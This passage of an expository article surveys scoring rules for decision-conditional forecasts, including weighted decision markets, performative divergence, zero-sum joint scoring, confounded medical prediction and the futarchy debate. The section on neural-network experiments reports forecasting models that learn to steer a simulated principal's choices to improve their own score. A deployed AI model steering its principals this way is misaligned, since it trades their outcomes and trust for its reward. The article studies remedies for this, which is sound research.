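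The equivalence concerns only expected scores, and the company's worst-case loss can be much larger than in ordinary prediction markets. Chen and colleagues find that this loss has no limit if the decision rule lets the probability of some action come arbitrarily close to zero. For a company with a fixed budget, they propose a rule called approx-max. The company calculates the most it could owe the traders for each action before weighting, and divides that by the budget to get the smallest probability it can assign to that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best action.

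Suppose a market under the Brier score opens at (0.5, 0.5) and closes at (0.5, 0.25). If campaign 1 runs and fails, the company owes the traders 0.1875 before weighting. A budget of 3.75 lets the company lower the probability of choosing campaign 1 to 5 percent, and a budget of 18.75 lets it go down to 1 percent. The formula also needs a small minimum probability, because it otherwise gives zero probability to a less promising campaign whose forecast has not moved since the market opened.

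Chen and Kash discuss some cheaper remedies. If traders trust that the market will reach the right forecast whatever they do, they can't gain by influencing the decision, and an ordinary proper score is enough. But a trader near the close has little reason to trust this. The company could also pay traders for their own forecasts without subtracting the previous trader's score, which restores the incentives of a single expert. Each payment adds to the cost, so Chen and Kash suggest making this offer to one randomly selected trader each hour or day.

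Even the weighted market guarantees honesty only for traders who consider one forecast at a time. A trader who plans to return may mislead others first and profit from correcting them later. In 2014, Chen and colleagues extended earlier results on prediction markets to cases where what traders know about one action is independent of the other actions. In those cases, the market eventually combines all their information, even if they plan ahead. It was an open question whether this also happens when the same information is relevant to several actions, as news about energy demand would be for both solar and wind.

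Trading also becomes more awkward. A contract in an ordinary prediction market might pay 1 if a product succeeds, but in a weighted decision market the payout depends on the probability of the chosen action, which nobody knows until the market closes. Chen and colleagues note that traders would need contracts with variable payouts or have to put up large sums in advance.

### Committing to the worse action

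Once the consultant reports honestly, the firm knows that campaign 0 is better. If the lottery then picks campaign 1, the firm lowers its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25 by keeping its promise. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who runs a market to choose between two developers and must be willing to hire the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior".

The incentive depends on what the consultant expects the firm to do. Suppose the firm announces probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but ignores the lottery whenever the draw selects the campaign with the lower forecast. The consultant is then scored only on the favoured campaign, and steering works again, with an expected score of about −0.197 compared with −0.263 for honesty. If the firm sometimes ignores the lottery and still divides the score by the announced probabilities, honesty is optimal only if the firm obeys at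 least 63 percent of the draws for the less promising campaign.

But the firm doesn't have to announce the probabilities in advance. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that it can read the forecasts first and then choose any nonzero probabilities, as long as it scores the experts accordingly. The experts only need to believe that it will do this. A firm with many small launches may be able to earn that trust, since a probability of 0.05 reduces its successes by only 0.0125 per launch in the two-action example. It is harder to believe that a company would appoint the worse of two candidates for chief executive because a lottery selected that candidate.

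For principals who cannot make such a promise, the 2014 paper suggests asking a single expert to recommend an action in return for a share of the profit, much like the utility score. The principal can then always follow the recommendation. Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can elicit the principal's preferred action exactly when a convex function (with a technical condition on its slopes) can represent her preferences over outcome distributions. Such a function can represent a preference for higher expected value, but not a preference for a lottery between two actions over either action alone. They left open how to combine recommendations from several experts.

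### When nobody knows the probabilities

A firm that runs its own lottery knows the probability of each option, so it can divide the score by that probability. But nobody sets the probability that a driver will take Route B after hearing a traffic forecast. If many drivers respond to the same forecast, the principal can estimate the probabilities from the share who take each route.

Boeken and colleagues simulate this approach using the decision rule from Example 8 and 2 to 46 observations per forecast. They compare the correct report (0.5, 0.25) with the incorrect report (0.7, 0.45). The estimated score is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the samples grow. They don't know whether an unbiased estimate exists.

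The bias arises because actions missing from the sample contribute nothing to the score. In Example 8, the less favoured campaign has a probability of 1/6, so it is missing from about 69 percent of samples with two launches and 16 percent of those with ten. If the firm divides by the observed shares, the consultant still does better by reporting (0.4, 0.4) than by reporting honestly with up to four launches. With four, the expected scores are about −0.344 for that report and −0.347 for the honest one. With five, they are −0.365 and −0.362, so the honest report becomes optimal.

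## Removing the reward for easy predictions

The weighted score fixes the weight of each campaign's entropy. The firm can also remove the entropies from the score. The consultant then loses points only for errors, and a correct forecast gets the same score however hard the outcome is to predict. To do this, the firm needs either several launches under the same forecast or a second consultant.

### Scoring only the error

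Boeken and colleagues define the performative divergence of a report as the expected score it loses compared with a correct forecast for the action taken. The average is over the actions that the report itself brings about. Write S̄(R, P) again for the expected score of a forecast R when the true distribution is P, Fa for the forecast for action a, and Pa for P(Y | A=a, do(F)). Then

Div(F) = Σ P(A=a | do(F)) × [S̄(Pa, Pa) − S̄(Fa, Pa)],

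where the sum runs over all actions. With the Brier score in the two-action example, this is

D0 × (F0 − 0.5)² + D1 × (F1 − 0.25)²,

where D0 and D1 are again the probabilities with which the firm runs the two campaigns. A low divergence is good, so the firm pays the consultant minus the divergence.

Theorem 5 of Boeken and colleagues concerns classes of models in which an observationally correct forecast always exists. For these classes, if the underlying score is strictly proper, the divergence is zero for observationally correct reports and positive for all others. Each bracket is at least zero because the score is proper, and the weights are probabilities, so the sum can't be negative. If the report is right about every action that can occur, every bracket with a positive weight is zero, and so the sum is zero. If it is wrong about one of them, that bracket and the sum are positive. The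 consultant can still shift weight from one campaign to the other, but gains nothing by doing so once both brackets are zero.

The theorem doesn't require forecast-invariance. In the example by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, a forecast p makes the true probability 0.9p + 0.05, and a forecast of 0.9 gets a better expected Brier score than 0.5, the only correct forecast. The divergence is (0.1p − 0.05)², which is zero only at 0.5. But the forecast nearly fulfils itself, so the penalty for reporting 0.9 is only 0.0016 and the incentive to report 0.5 is weak.

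According to the theorem, the divergence is also proper, which means that some report with the lowest divergence is right about the idle actions too. This requires a fully correct forecast to exist, but the printed theorem assumes only an observationally correct one. Boeken gives the stronger condition in his talk, and it always holds under forecast-invariance.

### Estimating the error from several launches

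The firm can't calculate the divergence without knowing the true success rates. But if the consultant cares only about the average payment, an unbiased estimate of the divergence creates the same incentives as the divergence itself, whatever the estimate's variance.

Suppose the firm launches one campaign n times under the forecast f, and a share p̂ of the launches succeed. The obvious estimate is (p̂ − f)², but chance variation in p̂ makes it too high by p(1 − p)/n on average. Lemma 1 of Boeken and colleagues corrects this by subtracting an estimate of the excess:

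(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

If the firm runs several campaigns, it averages these estimates, weighting each by the campaign's share of the launches.

If campaign 0 succeeds in six of ten launches and the forecast was 0.5, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative even though the true divergence can't, and the consultant then receives a small positive payment. If the true rate is 0.5, the estimate is negative after four, five or six successes, which happens about 66 percent of the time. More lopsided results give positive estimates, which bring the average to exactly zero.

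With a single launch, the correction becomes 0/0. No other formula would help, because the expected value of a payment based on one yes-or-no outcome is a straight line in p, while (p − f)² is a curve. With two launches, the estimate simplifies to

(y1 − f)(y2 − f),

the product of the two errors. Each error averages p − f, and the launches are independent, so the product averages (p − f)². With more launches, the formula in Lemma 1 equals the average of this product over all pairs.

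The logarithmic score has no unbiased estimate of this kind, because any payment based on a fixed number of yes-or-no outcomes has an expected value that is a polynomial in p, and the Shannon entropy is not a polynomial. For numerical outcomes, Lemma 1 uses the energy score, a strictly proper rule whose entropy is half the expected distance between two independent outcomes. The firm can estimate this entropy from the distances between pairs of observed outcomes.

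Boeken and colleagues require at least two observations of every action. In his talk, Boeken requires this only for actions with positive probability. A firm that chooses at random can't guarantee even this. Under the rule of Example 8, ten launches include exactly one of the less favoured campaign 32 percent of the time. The firm can then leave that campaign out of the estimate. This biases the estimate, but its expected value is still a weighted sum of squared errors, so honest reporting remains optimal.

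Independence between outcomes matters more. A hundred drivers stuck in the same traffic jam amount to only one observation. If two outcomes always coincide, the product of the errors is (y − f)², the Brier score with its sign reversed, and the score again rewards steering.

A similar problem arises if the consultant is unsure of the success rates. Boeken and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the true model. Suppose the consultant thinks campaign 0 is equally likely to have a success rate of 0.3 or 0.7, and is certain that campaign 1's rate is 0.25. If the firm runs the campaign with the higher forecast, the honest report (0.5, 0.25) leads it to run campaign 0. The forecast for that campaign will be off by 0.2 either way, so the consultant expects a divergence of 0.04. The consultant can reduce this to zero by steering the firm to campaign 1. Scoring by divergence therefore removes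 the reward for steering towards outcomes that vary less, but it rewards steering towards the campaign that the consultant knows more about.

### Steering without a reward or a penalty

When the consultant knows the success rates, the honest report and the steering report (0.2, 0.25) both have a divergence of zero under the max rule. Steering no longer has the advantage it had under the Brier score, but the consultant has no reason to avoid it. The firm may therefore still choose the worse campaign, even though the divergence here is observationally strictly proper and counterfactually proper. A token payment from a supplier would be enough to decide which report the consultant gives.

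The firm can break the tie by adding a share of the results, however small, to the payment. If the share is s, an honest consultant expects to earn 0.5s from it, and one who steers expects 0.25s. Under the max rule, honesty maximises both parts of the payment, so the firm doesn't need to know how far apart the campaigns are. It does need to know this when it adds an ordinary accuracy score to the utility score. The method also works for campaigns with more than two possible outcomes. The limit that Oesterheld and Conitzer proved doesn't apply, because it requires the expected payment to be linear in the true distribution, and the expected payment isn't linear when it is based on two launches.

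In Example 7, where the firm runs campaign 1 only if F0 is at most 0.4 and F1 is at least 0.4, the method deters the lie. The report (0.4, 0.4) now incurs a penalty of 0.0225, while an honest report incurs none. Every optimal report has F0 = 0.5, which leads the firm to run campaign 0 and is the correct forecast for it. F1 can take any value, because F0 = 0.5 already rules out campaign 1. The report (0.5, 0.9) therefore scores as well as the correct forecast, although Boeken calls the correct forecast the unique maximiser on one slide. Example 10 in the paper contains only the weaker claim that every optimal forecast is correct for campaign 0.

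If the firm adds the coin tosses of Example 8, (0.5, 0.25) becomes the only best report. The weighted score has the same property, but its payments can be very large. With two launches of one campaign, a payment based on the estimated divergence always lies between −1 and 0.25. However, errors about rarely chosen campaigns reduce the average payment only slightly. If a campaign runs 5 percent of the time, an error of 0.1 in its forecast lowers the average payment by 0.0005, compared with 0.01 under the weighted score.

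### A simulation of the estimates

Boeken and colleagues also used their simulation of the weighted score to examine the estimated divergence. The true divergence is zero for the correct report and 0.04 for the incorrect one, (0.7, 0.45). They conclude that the estimate in Lemma 1 is unbiased, while the simple plug-in estimate, (p̂ − f)², is biased in small samples and improves as the samples grow. With ten launches, the plug-in estimate for the correct report averages about 0.041, roughly the true divergence of the incorrect report.

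The number of runs is unclear, since the description first gives 10,000 datasets and then refers to "those 400 repetitions". Boeken and colleagues also plot medians, but unbiasedness is a property of the average. For ten launches of campaign 0 with a correct forecast, the median estimate is −0.017 even though the average is zero. The proof of Lemma 1 is therefore better evidence than the plots.

Both reports in the simulation favour campaign 0, so the plug-in estimate has the same bias for each and the comparison is fair. The comparison is not fair when a lie changes which campaign is chosen. Under the max rule, the bias is the entropy of the chosen campaign divided by n, so using the plug-in estimate restores a fraction 1/n of the old reward for steering, and with only one launch the score is the Brier score again.

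### Scoring two consultants against each other

Many decisions happen only once, so the firm has no repeated launches to learn from. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses a second forecaster instead. In one of its examples, an intensive care unit can give extra care to patients whose chance of dying is 90 percent without it and 20 percent with it. A model that forecasts both cases scores best by predicting 90 percent without the care and more than 90 percent with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the model's expected Brier score is −0.09 instead of the −0.16 it would get from honest forecasts.

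To remove this incentive, the principal pays each forecaster their own score minus the rival's. If one consultant reports Fa for the campaign that the firm runs and the other reports Ga, the first receives

−(Fa − y)² + (Ga − y)²,

and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The expected value for the first consultant is

−(Fa − pa)² + (Ga − pa)².

Both scores include the entropy pa(1 − pa), so subtracting one from the other cancels it. If the rival's forecast is correct, the difference is minus the forecaster's squared error, which the firm wanted to estimate from repeated launches. With more than two forecasters, each receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores.

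Hudson assumes that every forecaster knows the true distributions, and looks for equilibria, which are sets of reports where no forecaster can do better by changing only their own report. In Hudson's main rule for combining reports, the principal takes the highest forecast anyone gives for each action, and chooses the action with the highest such forecast. According to Theorem 2, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium when there are at least two forecasters. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are correct.

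Here is the proof for two consultants and the usual two campaigns. Either consultant can guarantee a score of zero by copying the rival, and the two scores always add up to zero, so both must expect zero in equilibrium. If one consultant forecasts more than 0.5 for some campaign, the firm acts on an exaggerated forecast. The other can then report the truth about the chosen campaign without changing the choice, because only the highest forecast counts, and expect a positive score. So no forecast can exceed 0.5 in equilibrium. If one consultant forecasts less than 0.5 for campaign 0, the other can report 0.5, which gets campaign 0 chosen, and again expect a positive score. Both consultants must therefore report 0.5 for campaign 0, and the firm runs it.

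Understating F0 no longer makes the firm choose campaign 1, because the firm still takes the rival's forecast of 0.5 into account. Exaggerating F1 does make the firm choose campaign 1, but a consultant who reports 0.51 for F1 against an honest rival expects to lose 0.0676.

The forecast for the rejected campaign can still be wrong, within limits. If one consultant's F1 is far off, the other can raise their own F1 to just above 0.5, get campaign 1 chosen and win by being less wrong. Under the Brier score, this works when the error in the first consultant's F1 is larger than the difference between the two success rates. In the two-action example that difference is 0.25, so the second consultant can't gain this way if the first reports any F1 from 0 to 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, they could gain if the first reports an F1 below about 0.08.

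Hudson also describes a rule that makes honesty about every action strictly optimal. The principal takes an action on which the forecasters disagree if there is one, and the best action otherwise. If both consultants report 0.4 for campaign 1, either can gain 0.0225 by switching to 0.25, which makes the firm run campaign 1. In the only equilibrium, both report (0.5, 0.25) and the firm runs campaign 0. The rule works because a rival who knows the truth can force a test of any false forecast. A single adviser can never have a strict incentive to be honest about every action when the report determines the choice. However, if the consultants' reports differ by a rounding error, the firm may run a terrible campaign because of it.

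Chen and colleagues' weighted score requires the principal to give every action some chance of being chosen. With rival forecasters, she can randomise more safely, choosing only among actions she finds acceptable. Under some conditions on her decision rule, all forecasts for those actions are correct in equilibrium.

These results use a symmetric base score, which, unlike the utility score, doesn't require the principal to put a value on each outcome. Hudson proves that a symmetric score can achieve this kind of honesty only if it is zero-sum. A longer account of the project, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, adds the condition that honesty must be strictly optimal for whichever action the principal takes. Without this condition, one could alter a zero-sum score for reports that never occur in equilibrium.

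The same account applies the idea to forecasts with no conditions attached. One forecaster publishes a forecast, and the others see it and submit theirs in secret. If the health authority intervenes with probability equal to the published forecast f, the chance of a severe wave is 0.8 − 0.55f. A published forecast of 0.7 therefore makes the true chance 0.415. A rival who submits 0.415 wins 0.081 from the first forecaster, which equals the performative divergence of the published forecast. The first forecaster avoids a loss only by publishing the correct forecast, about 0.516. When there are several correct forecasts, the forecasters don't care which one comes true, and the public may get a bad one.

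### Experiments with neural networks

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and chose actions at random, with a higher chance of choosing those with higher predicted utility. Hudson trained models on the logarithmic score, and the training accounted for how each prediction changed the principal's choice, so a model could learn to steer that choice.

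A model trained without a remedy became the most accurate about the actions the principal took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. Hudson compared it with two versions of zero-sum training. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson switched off random parts of the network to produce a slightly different set of predictions for the model to compete against. Accuracy and utility kept rising in both versions, and the differences from the model without a remedy were statistically significant. Hudson plots these results as curves and doesn't give final scores in the text.

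A second experiment started from a model that had already learned to steer. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as training in which predictions did not influence the choice. Competition between slightly different predictions removed the steering faster than either method and left the principal better off, but only its advantage over training without influence was statistically significant.

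These experiments test the method under easier conditions than the main theorem does. The simulated principal chose every action with some probability, so training occasionally tested each forecast. In a robustness check, Hudson limited the choice to actions with above-median expected utility and saw no major change. Switching to the Brier score, averaging the forecasts or using more than two forecasters made little difference either.

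### Rivals who collude or know different things

Consultants can't raise their combined score by colluding, because it is always zero. A consultant who knows the truth and reports it never expects a negative score, whatever the others do, so a group can't expect to gain at that consultant's expense.

A supplier who wants campaign 1 chosen could pay both consultants to report (0.2, 0.25), which would give each a score of zero. Either consultant could earn 0.09 by reporting 0.5 for campaign 0 instead, so the supplier has to offer each of them more than that. Consultants who expect to work together again may keep to the agreement for a smaller payment.

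Cooperation sometimes helps the firm. Suppose the firm averages the forecasts, which Hudson considers more realistic than taking the highest. The theorem still holds for two forecasters and a principal who maximises expected utility, but it can fail with five consultants. If all five report (0, 0.25), the firm runs campaign 1, and none can gain by deviating alone. The most a single consultant can do for campaign 0 is report (1, 0), which makes both averages 0.2, and a forecast of 1 for campaign 0 is as wrong as the others' forecast of 0. But if two consultants switch to (0.5, 0), the firm chooses campaign 0 and each of the two expects to gain 0.1875. Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if one counts only equilibria that no group can improve on together.

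The assumption of shared knowledge is harder to drop. Suppose one consultant knows the success rates and the other knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both campaigns. The ignorant consultant's Brier score is always −0.25, so subtracting it only adds a constant to the informed consultant's payment. If the firm averages the forecasts, reporting (0.2, 0.25) leads it to choose campaign 1 and earns the informed consultant 0.0625, while an honest report earns zero. Steering had the same advantage under the plain Brier score. If the rival is partly informed, the informed consultant gains most on the campaign that the rival misjudges most. Traders in a decision market have this incentive too. In the discussion of the longer account, Hudson suggests that such a market would work if the traders entering it could be paired off.

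When both consultants have private information, it is harder to say what an honest report is. A consultant is scored on campaign 1 only if the firm runs it, and the firm is more likely to run it if the rival has good news about it. The best report is therefore the chance of success given that the firm chooses the campaign, which can be higher than the consultant's own estimate. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a score that would elicit honest forecasts in this situation, and now doubts that one exists. The longer account includes a conjecture that forecasters who repeatedly announce predictions in public would come to share the same beliefs. The conjecture is unproven, and forecasters might mislead each other early on to gain later.

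For AI forecasters, Hudson proposes using two copies of one model, which would have the same knowledge. The incentive then depends on how the model reasons about the other copy. If it treats the other copy's forecast as fixed, honesty is optimal. If it expects the other copy to report whatever it reports, every report earns zero, so it has no reason to be honest.

All of this assumes that forecasters can influence the outcome only through their forecasts. A commenter on the longer account describes a forecaster who waits until everyone else has predicted that a candidate will win, then bribes the candidate to withdraw and bets on the opponent. Zero-sum scoring rewards this because the other forecasters' errors raise the briber's score.

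## When observed outcomes differ from outcomes under intervention

In the firm's case, campaign 0 succeeds half the time whatever the firm's reasons for running it. Boeken and colleagues assume more generally that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. They need this assumption because someone who uses a forecast to choose an action wants to know what the action would cause.

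If the assumption fails, P(Y | A=a) can differ from the interventional distribution, P(Y | do(A=a)), even when people take every action often. The contrast is now between these two distributions for the same action rather than between observed and unobserved actions.

### A useful drug with a bad record

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the mild ones. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 for severe patients and from 0.8 to 0.9 for mild ones. Out of 100 patients, the hospital can expect these numbers:

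| Patients | Number | Recover | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 40 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Severe, no drug | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Mild, drug | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Mild, no drug | 40 | 32 | 1.25 |

Of the 50 patients who take the drug, 29 recover, a rate of 0.58. Of the 50 who don't, 35 recover, a rate of 0.70. The drug helps both kinds of patient, but those who take it recover less often because most of them are severely ill. If everyone took it, the recovery rate would be 0.70, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.55.

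Let a forecaster report F1 for recovery with the drug and F0 for recovery without it. If the hospital applies the Brier score to its records, the expected score is

½ × [−(F1 − 0.58)² − 0.2436] + ½ × [−(F0 − 0.70)² − 0.21].

This peaks at F1 = 0.58 and F0 = 0.70, where it is about −0.227. A forecaster who reports the rates under intervention, 0.70 and 0.55, gets about −0.245.

The hospital can instead divide each patient's score by the probability that a patient of that severity receives the treatment this patient received. These are the inverse probability weights in the last column of the table. The weighted patients on the drug now consist of 50 severe and 50 mild cases, as if everyone had taken it, and so do the weighted patients without the drug. The expected score becomes

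−(F1 − 0.70)² − 0.21 − (F0 − 0.55)² − 0.2475,

which peaks at F1 = 0.70 and F0 = 0.55. Each score is strictly proper for one target and improper for the other.

A hospital that wants to know how many patients on the drug will need follow-up care under current practice should use the unweighted score. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs a forecast of the outcome under intervention, so each score must be divided by the probability of treatment given severity. Half of all patients get the drug, so dividing by the overall probability of treatment would double every score without changing which forecast has the highest expected score.

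The hospital could also ask for separate forecasts for severe and mild patients. Severity is the only factor in the example that affects both treatment and recovery, so among patients of the same severity, the observed distribution of outcomes matches the distribution under intervention, and the plain Brier score is proper for both.

If the hospital hasn't recorded severity, no scoring rule can elicit the effect of the drug. Without severity, its records would have the same distribution as those of a second hospital where doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug and the drug lowers the recovery rate from 0.70 to 0.58. As with the two firms that always run campaign 0, the same reports are therefore best at both hospitals, although the drug helps patients at the first and harms them at the second. If we know nothing about how the 50 untreated patients would have fared on the drug, the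 recovery rate with the drug for everyone could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.79.

Confounding also undermines conditioning on the action, the earlier remedy for forecasts that change their own outcome. Suppose doctors read the forecasts of 0.58 and 0.70, conclude that the drug is harmful and stop prescribing it. Recoveries fall from 64 to 55 in every 100 patients, whereas giving the drug to everyone would have raised them to 70. The forecast of 0.70 for untreated patients also becomes wrong, because the untreated group now includes all the severe patients. Conditioning on the action no longer makes the target forecast-invariant, since the forecast changes which patients are in each group. In the causal graph, the forecast and severity both influence treatment, and conditioning on this common effect makes them dependent. The forecasts under intervention, 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it,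 stay correct whatever the doctors do.

### Checking predictions about treatments that patients did not get

Medical statisticians face this problem when they evaluate models that predict a patient's risk with and without treatment. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023), Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson define the error of a forecast f under treatment a as the average of (Yᵃ − f)² over all patients, where Yᵃ is the outcome a patient would have under that treatment. Nobody can observe Yᵃ for patients who received something else, but the records identify the average under three assumptions:

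- **Consistency:** patients who received treatment a had the outcome Yᵃ. This can fail if the word "drug" in the records covers several doses.
- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under it. Statisticians also call this "no unmeasured confounding".
- **Positivity:** every kind of patient has some chance of receiving treatment a.

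If doctors gave the drug to every severe patient, positivity would fail for severe patients. The records would then contain no evidence about how these patients fare without the drug, just as the firm has no evidence about a campaign it never runs.

The forecast can use less information than the weights. In the hospital example, F1 is a single number for all patients, but the hospital needs their severity to score it. In practice, a doctor at the bedside may have far fewer measurements than researchers have in their data.

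Boyer and colleagues give two ways to calculate the error. One is the weighting already described, and the other is to estimate the average error among treated patients of each kind, then average these figures over the whole population. For F1 = 0.70, the expected squared error is 0.29 among severe patients on the drug and 0.13 among mild ones. Half the population is severe, so the average is 0.21, the same as the weighted score. Neither method requires the forecast to be good, so both can evaluate a badly designed model.

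The weighting method needs correct treatment probabilities. If the hospital put mild patients' chance of receiving the drug at 10 percent instead of the correct 20, the weight on those who received it would double, and the best report for F1 would move from 0.70 to about 0.77. Such errors matter more when treatment is rare. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* considers a model that estimates a 0.1 percent chance of treatment when the true chance is 1 percent, which raises a treated patient's weight from 100 to 1,000. An ordinary scoring rule may barely penalize this error, so the paper proposes a training rule that penalizes errors according to how much they distort the estimated treatment effect.

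The second method needs a correct model of the forecast's errors, so Boyer and colleagues combine it with the first. They start with the modelled error for every patient, then use the weighted records of those who received the treatment to correct for the difference between modelled and actual errors. These corrections average zero if the error model is right, even with the wrong weights, and they remove the error model's mistakes if the weights are right. With enough data, the result is therefore correct if either model is. But both models rely on the same recorded characteristics, so combining them doesn't protect against an unmeasured confounder.

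Treatment often changes over time, and many medical outcomes are times until an event. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend the evaluation to such data. To check a prediction of survival without treatment, they stop following each patient's record when treatment begins and give more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those dropped. The weights account for each patient's changing condition, because doctors often start treatment when a patient gets worse. The paper cites a review of 13 studies on prediction under interventions, none of which had assessed how well its predictions performed.

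Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they could also generate the outcomes if everyone had followed one treatment strategy. They compared it with a common shortcut, which evaluates predictions only on the patients who followed the strategy. When the model was right and the assumptions held, the weighted measures matched the true performance. The shortcut made correct predictions for untreated patients look badly calibrated, and it gave the model a worse average Brier score than a forecast of the same risk for everyone. In another scenario, the model overestimated the risks and was worse than such a forecast, but the shortcut made it look better than that forecast for untreated patients.

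They also applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between January 2014 and April 2019. Their models predicted the risk that a patient would die, or become too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1 percent without a transplant and 11.7 percent with one. These averages were close to the observed risks in the weighted data, which were 0.983 times the predicted risk without a transplant and 1.060 times with one. The AUC was 0.781 without a transplant but only 0.552 with one, so the predictions separated high-risk from low-risk patients much better for outcomes without a transplant than for outcomes with one.

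Keogh and van Geloven report that, without a transplant, the model's average squared error was 66.8 percent lower than that of a forecast giving everyone the same risk. This figure is hard to accept because a well-calibrated model with that reduction would have an AUC of at least 0.83, and they report 0.781.

### What a missing confounder does

Partial information about severity may remove only a small part of the bias. Suppose the hospital's records mix up mild and severe for one patient in five, but the prescribing doctors know the true severity. The errors are unrelated to treatment or recovery. If the hospital computes the weights from the recorded severity, the score peaks at about 0.61 with the drug and 0.66 without it. The correct figures are 0.70 and 0.55, so the drug still looks harmful when it actually helps, and the adjustment has removed only about a quarter of the bias.

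Checking calibration in the same records would not reveal the problem. A model built without information on severity would predict 0.58 and 0.70, and outcomes for new patients from the same hospital would match both numbers, because the predictions and the check share the same bias. Similarly, the close match between the liver model's predicted and observed averages is evidence about the effect of transplants only if the recorded characteristics account for the choice of who received one.

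Keogh and van Geloven also simulated data that violated their assumptions. The weighted measures were then biased, most visibly in some of the comparisons of average predicted and observed risk. But with one of their two ways of generating survival times, the weighted measures were still less biased than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons. That count pools several kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how well the method works under unmeasured confounding alone. The bias from unmeasured confounding depends on how strongly the unmeasured factor affects treatment and outcome, which can't be determined from the records.

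A randomised trial avoids the problem because a lottery assigns treatment regardless of the patient's condition. The firm that chooses between campaigns by lottery also avoids it.

### The dispute over conditional markets

Decision markets, which cancel the bets on every option that isn't chosen, usually have no such lottery. Robin Hanson gave the name "futarchy" to a form of government in which voters choose goals and prices in these markets determine which policies to adopt. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), objects that the prices estimate P(Y | A), whereas a decision requires P(Y | do(A)).

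In the hospital example, suppose traders bet on whether a randomly chosen patient will recover. One market cancels all bets unless the patient gets the drug, and the other cancels them if the patient gets it. A contract in either market pays $1 if the patient recovers. Traders who know how the doctors prescribe, but don't know this patient's condition, should pay 58 cents in the first market and 70 cents in the second. If all patients got the drug, 70 percent would recover, but anyone who pays 70 cents in the first market for that reason can expect to lose money.

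Dynomight's example is a pair of markets on Tesla's share price, one conditional on the board firing Elon Musk and the other on keeping him. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. Firing him would make the rumour more credible, and traders would worry that the chair might go on to damage the company. The price conditional on firing Musk could then be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would itself help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, had already described a similar problem with bets conditional on who wins a US presidential election.

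Hanson agrees that the prices are conditional estimates. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that they differ from causal estimates only when the decision draws on information that the prices lack. In his example, a board knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range of possible values. The prices can then favour keeping the chief executive even though the traders' own information favours dismissal. Hanson chose the numbers to produce a worst case, and found that the problem was rare when he varied the correlation between the two values.

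He recommends letting insiders trade or letting the market make the decision directly. Both remedies work in the hospital example. If the doctors trade on what they know about a severely ill patient, the prices move to 50 cents with the drug and 30 cents without it. If the hospital promises to follow the prices and ignore the patient's condition, treatment no longer depends on severity. The contracts are then worth 70 cents with the drug and 55 cents without it, so the patient gets the drug.

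In the comments under Dynomight's post, Hanson also replied that prices will settle on the conditional estimate that wins the most bets, and that this is the right estimate for decisions. That is true if the hospital has promised to follow the prices. If doctors keep prescribing as before, the most profitable prices are 58 and 70 cents, and an outsider who used them to choose a treatment would withhold a useful drug.

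Dynomight further argues that putting the market in charge isn't enough, because information may arrive between a trade and the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59 percent chance of being the kind that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being the kind that always lands tails. Each coin has a market, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher final price and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads. But if traders find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a bet on B stands only when B always lands heads, so an early contract on B is worth close to $1.

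Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this game as a real market in which he revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Coin B rose to 90 percent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The price is roughly what one would expect if traders allowed for some mistakes. If the market picks the wrong coin with probability α once the truth is out, a contract on B is worth

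0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α],

which equals 0.90 when α is about 14 percent.

The early price is a poor estimate of B's chance of heads, but it doesn't lead to a bad decision because traders know which coin is better by the time the market closes. If they make no mistakes, the organiser flips B if B always lands heads and A otherwise, and gets heads 83.6 percent of the time.

Dynomight then proposed a version where the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and the organiser flips the leading coin, and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals what kind of coin B is, so either event is equally likely to come first. Suppose B has the higher price before the reveal. A bet on B then stands if the market closes first, or if the organiser first reveals that B always lands heads. The probability that the bet stands is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59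 = 0.795, and the probability that it stands and wins is 0.59. The contract is therefore worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. Coin A's contract is worth only 60 cents, so the organiser flips the worse coin if the market closes first.

With these numbers, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But the same calculation puts coin B ahead whenever its chance of always landing heads is above about 43 percent, so the loss can be as large as 17 points.

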